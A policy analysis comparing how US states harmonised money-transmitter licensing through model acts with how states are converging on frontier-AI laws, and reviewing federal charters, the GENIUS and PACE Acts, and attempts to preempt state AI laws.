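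In 2004 the commission added reciprocity among the states that adopted the UMSA. Its drafting committee had considered exempting internet transmitters that held a licence in their home state, but rejected the idea and offered reciprocity to all transmitters. MTRA remarked that since only Vermont had passed the act, the clause would not apply anywhere else. That count was slightly low, since *Telegraphs, Steamships, and Virtual Currency* (Scott 2020), a Congressional Research Service report, lists Iowa and Washington as adopters in 2003 and the U.S. Virgin Islands in 2004. Still, a reciprocity clause does little for the first states that pass it, because there are almost no other states to reciprocate with.

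Texas followed in 2005, Hawaii in 2006, and Alaska and Arkansas in 2007. Puerto Rico joined in 2011, and South Carolina, North Carolina and New Mexico in 2016. Among the five most populous states, only Texas adopted the act. Scott adds that the adopters interpret it differently.

Requirements elsewhere still varied widely. Scott gives Alabama's minimum net worth as $5,000. Financial Innovation Now (2019), an alliance whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and PayPal, put the highest state minimum at $600,000. The alliance told CSBS that uniformity "has not been achieved" and asked CSBS to work with Congress on ways to make every state adopt the same law, including an optional federal licence.

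### Why the second act spread further

CSBS had already started on a new model act. An industry panel it convened in 2018 recommended simpler licensing and supervision, and a working group of state regulators published a draft based on the UMSA in September 2019. According to CSBS's *The Model Money Transmission Modernization Act Frequently Asked Questions*, comments on the draft showed that states and companies disagreed on too many points for it to go ahead. CSBS then set up a joint group of regulators and industry experts, which met weekly and wrote a new draft. The CSBS board approved the result, the Money Transmission Modernization Act (MTMA), in August 2021.

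The companies then helped get the model act passed. CSBS's *The Money Transmission Modernization Act* describes how they sent letters of support to state legislators, while CSBS ran workshops for the regulators who would have to explain the bill. A CSBS leaflet for legislators, *Money Transmission Modernization Act* (2022), warned that inconsistent state rules were "emboldening proponents of federal preemption". Legislators could therefore see passing the act as a way to keep control over payments companies.

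The MTMA also differs from a reciprocity clause because its main financial rule has an effect as soon as one state adopts it. The rule sets a minimum tangible net worth, which is a company's total assets minus its debts and intangible assets such as trademarks. Under the formula quoted in CSBS (2025), a licensee must have at least $100,000 or, if greater, the sum of 3 percent of its first $100 million of assets, 2 percent of assets between $100 million and $1 billion, and 0.5 percent of assets above $1 billion.

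For a company with $2 billion in assets, the minimum is $3 million plus $18 million plus $5 million, or $26 million. The company has only one balance sheet, so if Texas requires $26 million, that money also backs the company's obligations to customers in Montana, which has no licensing law. Vasile, who heads nonbank supervision at CSBS, writes in *New MTMA Guidance Brings Clarity to Stablecoin and Lease Accounting* that a firm licensed in any adopting state must comply "at the enterprise level". CSBS gives the example of a company in the Kraken group, which Texas ordered to maintain $48 million in capital wherever it operated.

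Once a large company meets the rule for Texas, it needs no additional net worth when Kansas passes the same rule, and it benefits if Kansas also drops its old definitions and forms. This gives national companies a reason to lobby for the act in every remaining state. This incentive probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the UMSA already required reserves to match everything a company owed its customers. The joint drafting and the fear of federal preemption were newer.

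The MTMA's net worth rule helps small companies less. If a state outside the MTMA still requires a flat $500,000, that older rule is stricter for any transmitter with less than about $17 million in assets, since 3 percent of $17 million is roughly $500,000.

### How many states, and 99 percent of what

On 17 November 2026, CSBS (2026) stated that 31 states had enacted the MTMA in full or in part, but that figure seems out of date. CSBS's legislative list includes 31 states with enactments or equivalent rules by the end of 2025. It also gives effective dates for four more that acted in 2026 (Alaska, Delaware, Louisiana and Oklahoma), which would bring the total to 35.

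Comparing that total with the UMSA's twelve adopters overstates the newer act's lead, because the total includes states that adopted only a few provisions. Utah, for instance, changed only its test for who controls a financial company. Counting only the states whose bills CSBS labels "full" gives 26, which excludes Maryland because it acted by regulation. That is still far more than the UMSA's five adopters in a similar period. Seven of the ten UMSA states have also passed at least part of the MTMA, so the MTMA is gradually replacing the UMSA.

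CSBS also states that the MTMA covers 99 percent of reported money transmission, a figure that counts all the business of every transmitter licensed in at least one adopting state. A few large companies with licences nearly everywhere move most of the money, so a handful of adoptions would probably have produced a similar percentage. The figure is a fair measure of the share of money that passes through companies that meet the net worth rule. But those companies can still face different rules in each state on which products need a licence, how large a bond to buy and what to print on a receipt.

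### The same act in different words

Cooley, a law firm that advises payments companies, reviewed the laws of 2024 in *US States Adopt Model Money Transmission Act, but Harmonization Remains Elusive* (2024) and found that the MTMA had made some differences among state laws worse. It counted six states that passed nearly the whole act that year, most of them with changes. Maine replaced the formula for the surety bond with a fixed amount and extended the rules on receipts to business payments, which the model excludes. Kansas required a renewal application, where the model requires only a fee.

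Some states departed from the model act, including Vermont and Massachusetts, which CSBS lists as full adopters. Connecticut copied less of the model and kept its own definition of the activities that need a licence. It also still lets transmitters hold gold in their reserves. In Vermont, a transmitter must give 30 days' notice of any change in its agents' locations and pay $25 for each new one, while the model lets companies report such changes quarterly. The Massachusetts version covers only consumer transactions, according to Alston & Bird's *The (Bay) State of the Model Money Transmission Modernization Act* (2025).

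The joint working group never reached consensus on the MTMA's article on virtual currency, so CSBS made it optional. By 2024 only Maine, Minnesota and North Dakota had adopted it, and Delaware followed in 2026. K&L Gates' *The Continuing Shift To Modern Money Transmission Laws* (2025) reports that Virginia, Mississippi and Colorado left the article out, and that Virginia also excluded virtual currency from its definition of money. South Dakota omitted the article too, but requires companies to hold the same kind and amount of currency that they owe customers. An exchange that holds customers' bitcoin therefore faces a full set of rules in Minnesota, a single rule in South Dakota and apparently none under Virginia's transmitter law.

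An employer that uses a payroll processor sends it the month's wages, and the processor pays the staff. If the processor fails before paying them, either the workers go unpaid or the employer pays twice, much as a remittance customer loses money when a transmitter fails. Scott reports that CSBS's 2019 draft left out payroll services. The final act counts them as money transmission.

Missouri kept that definition when it adopted the act in 2024, while the other five states that passed nearly the whole act that year exempted payroll companies. Nevada adopted the definition in 2023, but the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 430* (2025) exempts companies that do only payroll.

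Nebraska reversed course even faster. The *Nebraska Money Transmitters Act* (Nebraska Department of Banking and Finance, 2025), which took effect in October 2025, treats payroll processing as money transmission. Less than five months later, the Nebraska Legislature (2026) exempted any processor that has fewer than 20 full-time payroll staff or serves fewer than 50 employees living in the state, provided it meets conditions such as a clean criminal record. The exemption began on 18 July 2026, according to the Nebraska Department of Banking and Finance's *Updates to Nebraska Consumer Financial Services Laws* (2026). CSBS's list gives the date as 26 February, so a small processor relying on the list would have thought itself exempt almost five months early.

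| | Missouri | Nevada | Nebraska |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's payroll definition | 2024 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Later change | None listed by August 2026 | Exemption for payroll-only companies | Exemption for small processors |
| Processor with 15 staff that pays 200 workers in the state | Needs a licence | No licence | No licence |
| Processor with 30 staff that pays 200 workers in the state | Needs a licence | No licence | Needs a licence |

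Although all three states started from the same sentence, a payroll processor with 30 staff still has to read three statutes. Iowa and Minnesota also added payroll exemptions after adopting the act. Michigan legislators introduced two rival versions in 2026, one that covers payroll processors and one that exempts them. Most states that depart from the model act on this point exempt payroll processors, so Missouri, which followed the text, is now unusual.

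### Guidance for a text that examiners read differently

States can also apply the same wording differently. CSBS acknowledges that "uneven adoption and interpretation" have led examiners and their head offices to apply the MTMA differently. It now lets people submit questions about the act through an online form, and a committee of state supervisors approves common answers to some of them. The first answer, in May 2025, concerned virtual currency and net worth. Two more followed in 2026, one on leases and one on stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar.

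Whether a transmitter meets its net worth requirement can depend on whether an examiner counts stablecoins as "tangible" assets. Suppose a company needs a tangible net worth of $3 million. It has $94 million in debts and $100 million in assets, including $4 million in stablecoins. If an examiner in one state treats the stablecoins as tangible, the company's tangible net worth is $6 million and it passes. If an examiner in another state treats them as intangible because they have no physical form, its tangible net worth is $2 million and it fails.

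CSBS's *Stablecoin Tangibility* (2026) treats stablecoins as tangible if they appear on the company's balance sheet and the holder has an unconditional contractual right to exchange them with the issuer for cash at face value. A right to receive Treasury securities instead is not enough. Other cryptocurrencies are unlikely to qualify.

CSBS cannot order a state to follow this answer. In its 2025 guidance, it asked adopting states to interpret their own laws this way, using the broad administrative authority in section 4.01(b) of the act. A state that copied only selected parts of the act may not be able to do so. Cooley's *CSBS interpretive guidance clarifies some stablecoins may be included* describes the 2026 guidance as nonbinding and consistent application by all state departments as doubtful. A company can still show the guidance to an examiner who disagrees, and the UMSA's adopters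 had nothing comparable.

### How New York and Illinois came to share California's text

The frontier AI laws became similar because New York and Illinois used much of the text California had already enacted. No equivalent of CSBS drafted a neutral version first.

New York did not start from California's law. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act three months before Governor Newsom signed California's, and only later amendments brought the two closer together. The amendments also delayed enforcement until January 2027 to give developers more time to prepare, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

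New York moved closer to California on definitions and penalties but kept its own reporting and filing duties. Unlike California, it also exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. Some American universities take in more than $500 million a year, so one that trained a sufficiently large model could count as a large frontier developer in California but be exempt in New York.

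Illinois then borrowed from both. Its drafters copied the undefined term "large frontier model" from New York, which suggests that they worked directly from New York's text. Illinois courts would not have to follow any interpretation that New York courts give the term.

States that adopted the MTMA started from the same text, but their laws then diverged. In frontier AI, New York brought its law closer to California's, and Illinois then added an audit requirement that neither state had. Developers now have a common vocabulary, but the next state may still add requirements of its own.

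### Colorado's working group and a rival model bill

Legislators also tried to agree on AI rules before any state had passed them. Colorado's original AI Act of 2024 came out of a multistate working group of lawmakers who wanted to introduce similar bills in their own states. Most other states did not copy it. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it.

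Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the act but warned that it would create a "complex compliance regime" for everyone who developed or used AI, and he asked Congress for a national approach that would limit such laws, according to the R Street Institute's *A Sensible Approach to State AI Policy*. He later signed the narrower replacement, which gave other states even less reason to copy the original.

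The number of companies affected probably explains much of the difference. California's law mainly affects a few very large developers, but Colorado's act applied to employers, lenders and landlords as well as software companies, so the same bill had potential opponents in every state.

R Street wanted states to use a different text, the model AI act written by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of mostly conservative state legislators and companies. R Street promoted the act after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter frontier bill. At the time, according to one tracker, states had passed 80 AI measures, and 762 were pending in 45 states.

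Under ALEC's model, a state would create an AI office to look for gaps in existing law and for rules that hinder AI. State agencies would list how they use AI, and the state would also list existing regulations that affect AI. A "learning laboratory" could then sign agreements with companies to relax particular rules for a limited time and number of users. Utah already had a similar laboratory.

The model might well prevent unnecessary laws, as R Street hopes, but it would do little to make the remaining laws uniform. Each state's office would decide which gaps to fill, and an agreement with Utah would not protect a company from a rule in Texas. A company could sign agreements with ten states under identical statutes and still have ten different sets of conditions to follow. The UMSA had the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it left some amounts in brackets and legislatures filled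 in different numbers.

### Whether California's text already covers the country

The MTMA's net worth rule covers the whole company because the company has one balance sheet. A safety framework has a similar effect, because a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic offers much the same models in every state and publishes one framework. If the developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and keeps that promise, people in Ohio benefit as much as people in California. Morrison Foerster also says that California's law is not expressly limited to developers based there. By CSBS's way of counting, California alone could claim to cover nearly the whole American frontier AI industry.

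That claim would be weaker than the one for the MTMA. An adopting state requires a transmitter with $2 billion in assets to hold $26 million, and an examiner can check whether it does. California only requires a developer to write about certain subjects, so the part that becomes national is closer to a list of topics than to a standard.

California supplied the outline, but later states can demand more within it. A developer that writes one framework for both California and New York will write it to satisfy New York, which asks for each subject "in detail". From 2028, readers in all 50 states will also be able to use the audit the developer publishes for Illinois. Payments companies already face this pattern, since a small transmitter has to meet the strictest net worth rule among the states where it is licensed, whichever legislature wrote it.

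Other duties don't spread this way. An incident report goes to the state that requires it, and each register covers only developers with business in that state. The same is true of laws on the use of AI. A software company might give the same documentation to all its customers, but a landlord in Phoenix would not owe rejected applicants the explanation that Colorado's new law requires of a landlord in Denver. These duties would be uniform only if other states passed the same law, and the same goes for the treatment of payroll companies.

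Enforcement is another reason for more states to copy the text. Any state that licenses a money transmitter can suspend the licence, whether or not it has passed the MTMA. If an AI developer breaks its own framework, the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois can sue under their frontier laws, but Ohio's cannot, even though people in Ohio use the same models every day. An identical Ohio law would let the state's attorney general sue and would add little to the developer's paperwork.

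A drawback of copying a statute is that the copies don't change when someone amends the original. CSBS maintains the MTMA and answers questions about it, however imperfectly, but no one does this for the frontier laws. By January 2027, California is due to review the definitions that New York and Illinois borrowed, which could lead to the first such amendment. If its legislature then raised the computing threshold tenfold, a developer whose largest model fell between the old and new thresholds would still need a framework in New York and Illinois, but not in California.

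## Federal alternatives to state payment licences

Congress could remove the differences between state payments statutes by passing one law that displaces them all, but it never has. Instead, the federal government has offered certain companies its own permission to replace state licences. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks, made the first attempt.

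### A charter that no company received

In December 2016 the OCC announced a national bank charter for financial technology companies that took no deposits, and in July 2018 it began accepting applications. Its rules required a specialised bank to take deposits, pay cheques or lend. The OCC counted electronic payments as a modern form of paying cheques, so a payments app could qualify for the charter and give up its state licences.

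New York's financial regulator and CSBS each sued the OCC in 2017. Both cases failed because the OCC had not yet decided whether to accept applications, and both plaintiffs sued again after it did. In New York's second case, a federal judge ruled in 2019 that a national bank must take deposits, because the National Bank Act's phrase "the business of banking" includes doing so. He set aside the OCC's rule for companies that don't take deposits.

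In *Lacewell v. OCC* (2021), the federal appeals court in New York reversed a trial judge's ruling for the state without deciding whether he had read the statute correctly. New York had argued that its residents would lose the protection of state law and that its regulator would lose the fees licensed companies pay. The court held that neither could happen until the OCC chartered a fintech company that did not take deposits, which it had not done. New York therefore lacked standing, because it could not show the concrete injury required to sue, and it had sued too early. Judges in Washington, D.C., dismissed CSBS's first two suits for similar reasons. CSBS dropped a third, over an application from the lender Figure, after Figure changed its plans and sought deposit insurance.

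The states lost in court, but the OCC never issued a charter. The first company to accept one would have given the states the injury they needed to sue, and the 2019 ruling against the OCC suggested that they might then win. That risk probably deterred applicants.

The charter still put pressure on the states. Nine months after the OCC's announcement, Washington's regulator proposed sharing licence reviews, and seven states signed an agreement to do so five months later. Banking Exchange's *States begin fintech license streamlining* described the state system as "pushing back". The timing alone does not prove that the OCC caused the change, since companies had complained about repeated applications for years. But CSBS later gave legislators a leaflet that listed federal preemption as a reason to pass its model act.

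The OCC tried again in 2020, when Acting Comptroller Brian Brooks said it would accept applications for a charter aimed at payments companies. According to Banker & Tradesman, CSBS's president called this an "unconstitutional expansion of power" and accused the OCC of ignoring a federal court ruling. The same article covered the states' pilot of a single examination for large transmitters. The pilot removed some of the duplication that made the federal charter attractive.

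### The GENIUS Act: a federal licence for stablecoins

The *GENIUS Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025, was the first federal statute to displace state payment licences. The Act covers only payment stablecoins, which the issuer must promise to redeem for a fixed amount of money.

Stablecoin holders, like a money transmitter's customers, depend on the company's reserves if it fails. The act requires issuers to hold at least one dollar in cash, bank deposits, short-term Treasury securities or similar assets for every dollar of tokens. Once the act takes effect, anyone who knowingly takes part in issuing stablecoins in the United States without approval faces up to five years in prison, the same maximum as for running an unlicensed money transmitter.

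An approved issuer can be a subsidiary of an insured bank or credit union, a company approved by the OCC, or a company approved by a state. For the first two, section 5(h) overrides "any State requirement for a charter, license, or other authorization to do business". A company with OCC approval can therefore issue stablecoins to customers in every state without a state licence.

The OCC must decide within 120 days of receiving a substantially complete application, or the company is approved automatically. The Uniform Money Services Act suggested the same time limit to the states in 2000, but the OCC's single deadline covers the whole country.

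A company with no more than $10 billion of stablecoins outstanding can choose state regulation over federal regulation if the state's rules are "substantially similar" to the federal ones. The state must certify that they are, and a committee of the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation must agree unanimously. A state-approved issuer must come under joint state and federal supervision within 360 days of passing $10 billion, or stop issuing new tokens until it falls below that threshold. Federal regulators can waive this requirement and let the state remain the only supervisor.

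Under section 7(f), one state's approval of an issuer can bind other states, which has never been the case for money transmitters. If Texas has a certified regime and approves an issuer, Ohio cannot require that issuer to get an Ohio licence. Ohio's other laws apply to the issuer only as far as they would apply to a federally approved one, and Texas law fills any gap. The states failed to achieve this kind of binding reciprocity through a model act and never attempted it through a compact. The federal committee's review addresses the usual objection to reciprocity, that Ohio's customers would depend on a state with weak rules, but it does not guarantee that the approving state has enough examiners.

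The states worry that the review will leave them little to decide. Law360's *States Concerned By Treasury's 'OCC-Centric' Stablecoin Plan* reports that state regulators have urged the Treasury to look beyond the OCC's standards when it judges their regimes. If the Treasury measured every state against the OCC's rules, choosing a state regulator would change who examines an issuer but not the rules it follows.

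The act leaves state consumer protection laws in force, except for licensing laws. For example, Ohio's attorney general could sue an issuer that lied to customers about its fees, even though Ohio could not make the issuer apply for a licence. CSBS asked Congress to make this clearer because another section gives the OCC exclusive power to regulate and supervise the companies it approves. According to Davis Polk's *OCC proposes regulatory framework*, the OCC's proposed rule accepted that state consumer laws apply unless another federal law displaces them, as may happen when the issuer is a national trust bank. Customers' protection under state law could therefore depend on the issuer's legal form.

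Federal regulators missed the GENIUS Act's July 2026 deadline for writing the rules (The Block, *OCC races to finalize GENIUS Act stablecoin rules by November*, 2026). The OCC issued its main rule in October, effective 18 January 2027 (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026). Rules on money laundering and sanctions will follow separately.

### The clause that reaches beyond stablecoins

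Under section 16(d) of the act, a state-chartered bank with a subsidiary that issues stablecoins may carry out ordinary money transmission or hold assets for customers in any state through that subsidiary. The bank's home state must require it to maintain adequate capital and liquidity. Other states can still check whether it follows the consumer laws they have authority to enforce.

Because the clause does not require deposit insurance, an uninsured bank could set up a small stablecoin business in order to run a large remittance business nationwide, and Ohio could not require it to get a transmitter's licence. CSBS called this an "unprecedented erosion" of the authority of the states where the customers live.

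In *Stablecoin Framework Must be Sustainable*, a statement on the House's passage of the GENIUS Act, CSBS asked Congress to remove section 16(d) through later digital asset legislation and to amend section 5(h) so that a state would keep full authority to approve the stablecoin subsidiaries of its own banks. The Clarity Act, the pending cryptocurrency bill, was the obvious place to make these changes. CSBS acknowledged in May 2026 that the bill's drafters had narrowed its preemption of state money transmission rules. But the Senate vote failed in September, so CSBS could not use the bill to change the GENIUS Act, at least for now.

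CSBS's complaint about section 16(d) is stronger than its general complaint about federal preemption. The rest of the act replaces state licences with federal approval or with a state regime that federal officials have reviewed. But section 16(d) lets a bank enter Ohio's remittance market based on its home state's rules, even though federal officials have reviewed only the bank's stablecoin business.

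### National trust banks and the Fidelity letter

The OCC has also turned to national trust bank charters, which are legally safer than the charter it announced in 2016. National trust banks mainly manage or safeguard assets for customers, and the National Bank Act explicitly allows the OCC to charter banks that do only this and related work. A company with this charter does not have to rely on the disputed claim that payments alone count as banking.

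On 12 December 2025 the OCC conditionally approved trust charters for the cryptocurrency businesses Circle, Ripple, Paxos, BitGo and Fidelity Digital Assets. More companies applied for national charters in 2026, and some failed to get them. Wise, a money transfer company that six states had fined in 2025 over its money laundering controls, was rejected. A rejected company can continue to operate under its state licences.

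Fidelity Digital Assets was a New York trust company with transmitter licences in many states. After becoming a national bank, it told Iowa that it was giving up its licence there. Iowa replied that its law exempted only banks with federal deposit insurance, which Fidelity's new bank did not have, and asked for the legal basis of the surrender. According to Stinson's *OCC Issues Interpretive Letter Confirming Preemption of State Money Transmission Laws*, Iowa's exemptions generally follow the states' model act, so other states that adopted it could have raised the same objection.

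The company asked the OCC to confirm that it did not need a licence. The OCC replied in *Applicability of State Money Transmitter Licensing Requirements* (2026), which is dated 12 May and was released on 9 June, according to McDermott's *OCC indicates broad National Bank Act preemption of state MTL regimes* (2026).

The letter gives two reasons. First, a state may not prevent or significantly interfere with a national bank's use of its federal powers. If the bank needed Iowa's licence, Iowa could refuse or revoke it and so block a business that federal law permits. Second, generally only the OCC may exercise "visitorial" powers over a national bank, meaning the right to inspect and supervise it. A transmitter licence would let Iowa demand reports, examine the bank's books and take enforcement action against it.

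A 2020 OCC letter dealt with national trust banks acting as trustees or in similar roles. Stinson notes that the letter left doubt about their other activities, such as simply moving a customer's money. The new letter covers both kinds of activity. Venable's *OCC Draws a Bright Line on State Money Transmission Licensing* (2026) says the OCC went beyond the facts of the Iowa dispute to reaffirm a broader principle.

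The letter states the OCC's view of the law, and a court could disagree, but the OCC has strong precedents. In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), the Supreme Court said that the American banking system "has never permitted States to license, inspect, and supervise national banks". Congress later reversed the part of that decision that extended the same protection to national banks' state-chartered subsidiaries, but it kept the rule for the banks themselves.

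After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress set special conditions for OCC decisions that preempt state consumer financial laws. The OCC says in a footnote that those conditions do not apply because a licensing law is not a consumer financial law. This is the most debatable step in its argument, and state regulators would find it hard to accept, since the reserve, the bond and the examinations all exist to protect consumers. Critics of the OCC's broader position on preemption say the agency is reviving an approach that Congress curtailed after the crisis (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court*).

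States keep some power over national banks. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court allowed state attorneys general to sue national banks under state laws that federal law does not displace. But the attorneys general cannot inspect a bank first, so they must usually wait for a complaint or a leak. Until then, customers of an uninsured trust bank rely on the OCC to find problems, and they have neither deposit insurance nor the bond that a state payment licence requires.

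### The PACE Act: forty licences for access to fifty states

None of these routes helps an ordinary remittance company that wants to remain one, but a bill in Congress would. Representatives Young Kim, a Republican, and Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, introduced the Payments Access and Consumer Efficiency Act, or *PACE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as H.R. 8395 on 21 April 2026. The bill would let a company with at least 40 active state transmitter licences register with the OCC and then provide payment services in any state. State-chartered banks and credit unions could register too, but the clause on operating in any state covers only licence holders.

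The registration in the bill would work as a licence. The OCC would judge whether an applicant had adequate money, expertise and management, could meet the bill's standards, and would benefit the public. It could refuse a company that failed these tests and revoke the registration of one that no longer met them. A complete application would be approved automatically if the OCC did not decide within 180 days. But in the first months the OCC could take up to 240 days to check that an application was complete, so an early applicant might wait up to 420 days.

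Registered companies would have to back every dollar they owed customers with safe assets, mostly cash, bank deposits and Treasury securities due within 93 days. They would also follow capital and risk management rules modelled on those for stablecoin issuers. If a company failed, a state regulator would wind it up outside the bankruptcy courts, and customers would be paid before everyone except secured creditors and the officials running the process. The OCC would step in if the state did not act promptly. However, a company may hold licences in 40 states, and the bill does not specify which state's regulator would take charge.

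A New York licence currently lets a company operate only in New York. Under the PACE Act, it would count as one of the 40 licences a company needs for national access. The company could choose which states to get them from and leave out the slowest and strictest. If New York refused a company that had licences in 40 other jurisdictions, the company could register with the OCC and serve New Yorkers anyway. The bill counts the District of Columbia and the territories as states, which gives companies more to choose from.

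The bill is also vague about how much authority states would keep. It has no clause that expressly overrides state licensing, as section 5(h) of the GENIUS Act does, and none that preserves state consumer protection law. A registered company could enter New York without a licence, but a court might have to decide whether New York could still examine it or enforce its rules on receipts and refunds. The bill does not list having fewer than 40 licences among the grounds for revoking a registration, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that fell below that number.

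### Who the PACE Act leaves out

In 2019 only about 14 percent of licensed transmitters would have met the 40-licence test. Companies rarely start with a national network. Of the 92 companies that got their first licence through NMLS in 2019, 67 were licensed in only one state when CSBS published the count, 10 in two to nine states, and 15 in ten or more.

Under the cost formula given earlier, the bill would save a start-up little. The start-up in the illustrative example paid $733,000 a year to serve 49 states. With 40 licences it would pay $643,000, a saving of 12 percent, but it would also have to pay to meet the OCC's requirements. FaceCash, which closed while trying to get a California licence, would have gained nothing.

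The bill's main attraction for large companies is that a registered company could ask the Federal Reserve for an account with direct access to its payment networks, including FedNow, which settles payments at any hour. Transmitters now generally have to go through a bank, which charges them and can close their accounts. The Federal Reserve would have 120 days to answer, with a possible extension of 60, and a request it didn't answer in time would again be approved automatically.

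*Lawmakers spar over payment rails* (Payments Dive, 2026) reports that Stripe's vice chair, Eileen O'Mara, told a House Financial Services Committee hearing on 24 June 2026 that the "patchwork quilt" her company works within leaves small businesses unsure when their money will clear. But holding 49 licences does not make a company's payments clear more slowly. Access to the Federal Reserve's networks could solve the problem she described, and Congress could grant that access without changing who licenses the company.

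Banks oppose the bill because they would face new competitors on networks they now control. Paige Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, a bank trade group, told the committee that access to central bank accounts can create risks for the payment system and financial stability. Her group has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the Federal Reserve has been cautious too. It proposed its own limited account, open only to banks and credit unions.

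The hearing is the bill's last reported step, and the bill has not become law. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### CSBS's case and the industry's answer

CSBS has argued mainly against the OCC's charters, the GENIUS Act and other federal proposals, but most of its points would also apply to the PACE Act. It says customers are safer when the state they live in can license and examine the companies that hold their money. In 2024 Treasury official Nellie Liang called for federal minimum standards for transmitters, including consistent reserve requirements and power to intervene at once in a crisis, according to American Banker's *State regulators push back on Treasury call for federal payments rules*. CSBS replied that the lack of a federal regulator "does not, in and of itself, constitute a regulatory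 gap".

Its president, Brandon Milhorn, also argues that preemption would undermine the state laws that encouraged competition and experiment in digital assets, as quoted in *State Banking Regulators Urge Revisions to Digital Asset Bill*. Hawaii's experience supports him to some extent. Its rules drove Coinbase away, but other states did not make the same mistake, and Hawaii later exempted companies like Coinbase. The argument is weaker for customers in a state that has not yet corrected its mistake.

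The industry replies that a company should be able to follow one set of rules. In *Reps. Liccardo and Kim Introduce Bipartisan PACE Act*, from Rep. Liccardo's office, supporters describe a uniform federal framework under OCC supervision, open to companies that have already satisfied 40 regulators. That condition is a concession to the states because it keeps their licences as the way into the market. It also weakens the claim that the bill would make the rules uniform, since a company would follow the OCC's rules on top of those of the 40 states.

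The failure of FTX US suggests that customers would lose little protection if a company had 40 licences instead of 49, but it does not show that the OCC would have done better than the states. Under a federal licence, customers would depend heavily on a single examiner, and a company turned down by a demanding state could operate there anyway. How much protection customers would lose depends on whether the OCC would examine these companies as closely as the best states do, and it has not yet supervised them under such a licence.

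### Why the state licence has survived

| Federal route | Who can use it | What the states keep | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fintech charter | Companies without deposits that lend or pay cheques | Lawsuits under state laws that federal law does not displace | Never issued |
| National trust charter | Companies that mainly manage or safeguard assets | The same | In use |
| GENIUS Act | Stablecoin issuers | Consumer protection law, and supervision of state-approved issuers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
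| PACE Act | Transmitters with 40 licences, and state banks and credit unions | Their licences as the entry requirement; the rest is unclear | Bill in the House |

Congress and the OCC have made these federal routes optional, so the states still license every company that does not qualify or does not apply. Stablecoin issuers are a partial exception because they must get approval from a federal or state regulator, though smaller ones can choose a state.

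The federal alternatives are also narrow. Congress acted on stablecoins, a new product whose issuers wanted legal recognition, and left the rules on older products almost untouched. It may also act on earned wage access, which gives workers part of their wages before payday. In June 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 29 to 22 for a bill that would set national standards for it (Williams, 2026, *House finance committee passes EWA bill, among others*). CSBS (2026) had objected in February that a draft would broadly preempt state law.

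State consumer laws have mostly survived because Congress could remove the duplicated approvals without overriding those laws. An issuer can comply with 50 laws against deceiving customers by being honest, but it would have to apply separately under each state's licensing law. The distinction is less clear in practice, since states also use licensing to detect deception before customers complain.

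The GENIUS Act also came late, 118 years after New Jersey's statute and 31 years after Congress asked the states to make their licensing laws uniform. By then the largest transmitters had already paid for their licences, so they had less reason than newcomers to push for a federal replacement. Those licences may even have become an advantage, because the PACE Act would make them an entry requirement that newcomers could not easily meet.

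Federal supervision would be optional, but if the few companies that move most of the money switched to a full federal charter, the states would lose those companies' fees and quarterly reports. They would be left with hundreds of small transmitters, which cost more to supervise for each dollar they handle. The PACE Act would do less damage to the states' budgets, because its 40-licence rule would keep most of the large companies paying most of the states.

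An optional federal permission would appeal less to AI developers than to payments companies. Payments companies accept federal examiners because they can then drop dozens of state licences. An AI developer in New York or Illinois only has to file and report, so it would gain little from volunteering for a stricter federal regime. Developers that want relief from state rules therefore have more reason to ask Congress to override those rules.

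## Attempts to override state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states and cities from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI for ten years. New York's legislature had not yet passed the RAISE Act, and California's governor signed his state's frontier AI law four months later.

### A ten-year ban with nothing in its place

Republicans put the ban, which became known as the moratorium, into a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Senate's Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget, and a ban on state laws is hard to present as a budget measure, so the Senate Commerce Committee tied it to federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes.

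The House version of the ban would have kept courts from applying a state's AI law, while the Senate version would have let a state keep its law if it gave up the broadband money.

According to Bullock's *AI Federalism* (2025), supporters also renamed the ban a "temporary pause", cut it from ten years to five and exempted "generally applicable" laws, such as a fraud statute that treats a chatbot like any other tool. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Some senators who had wanted it voted to remove it once negotiations had failed, so the margin overstates the opposition. Still, 40 state attorneys general had opposed the ban, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported it, although he had signed the broadest AI law of any state.

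In November 2025 Republicans tried to add an override of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. The bill became law without it.

Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, points out that Congress has removed state rules before without replacing them. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services", and Congress cut its own rules on the same subjects. But states kept their laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licences. The AI moratorium was closer to a ban on all state laws about aeroplanes. Congress has passed a similarly broad override for medical devices, but it also built a detailed federal approval system for them.

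### What an executive order can do

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome, and to make states with such laws ineligible for part of their broadband funding.

The order could not void any of those laws. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, state law gives way to the Constitution, treaties, federal statutes and regulations that Congress has authorized. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, so it does not bind California's attorney general, who can keep enforcing the state's frontier law even if the Commerce Department objects to it. To stop him, the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution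 or conflicts with a federal statute.

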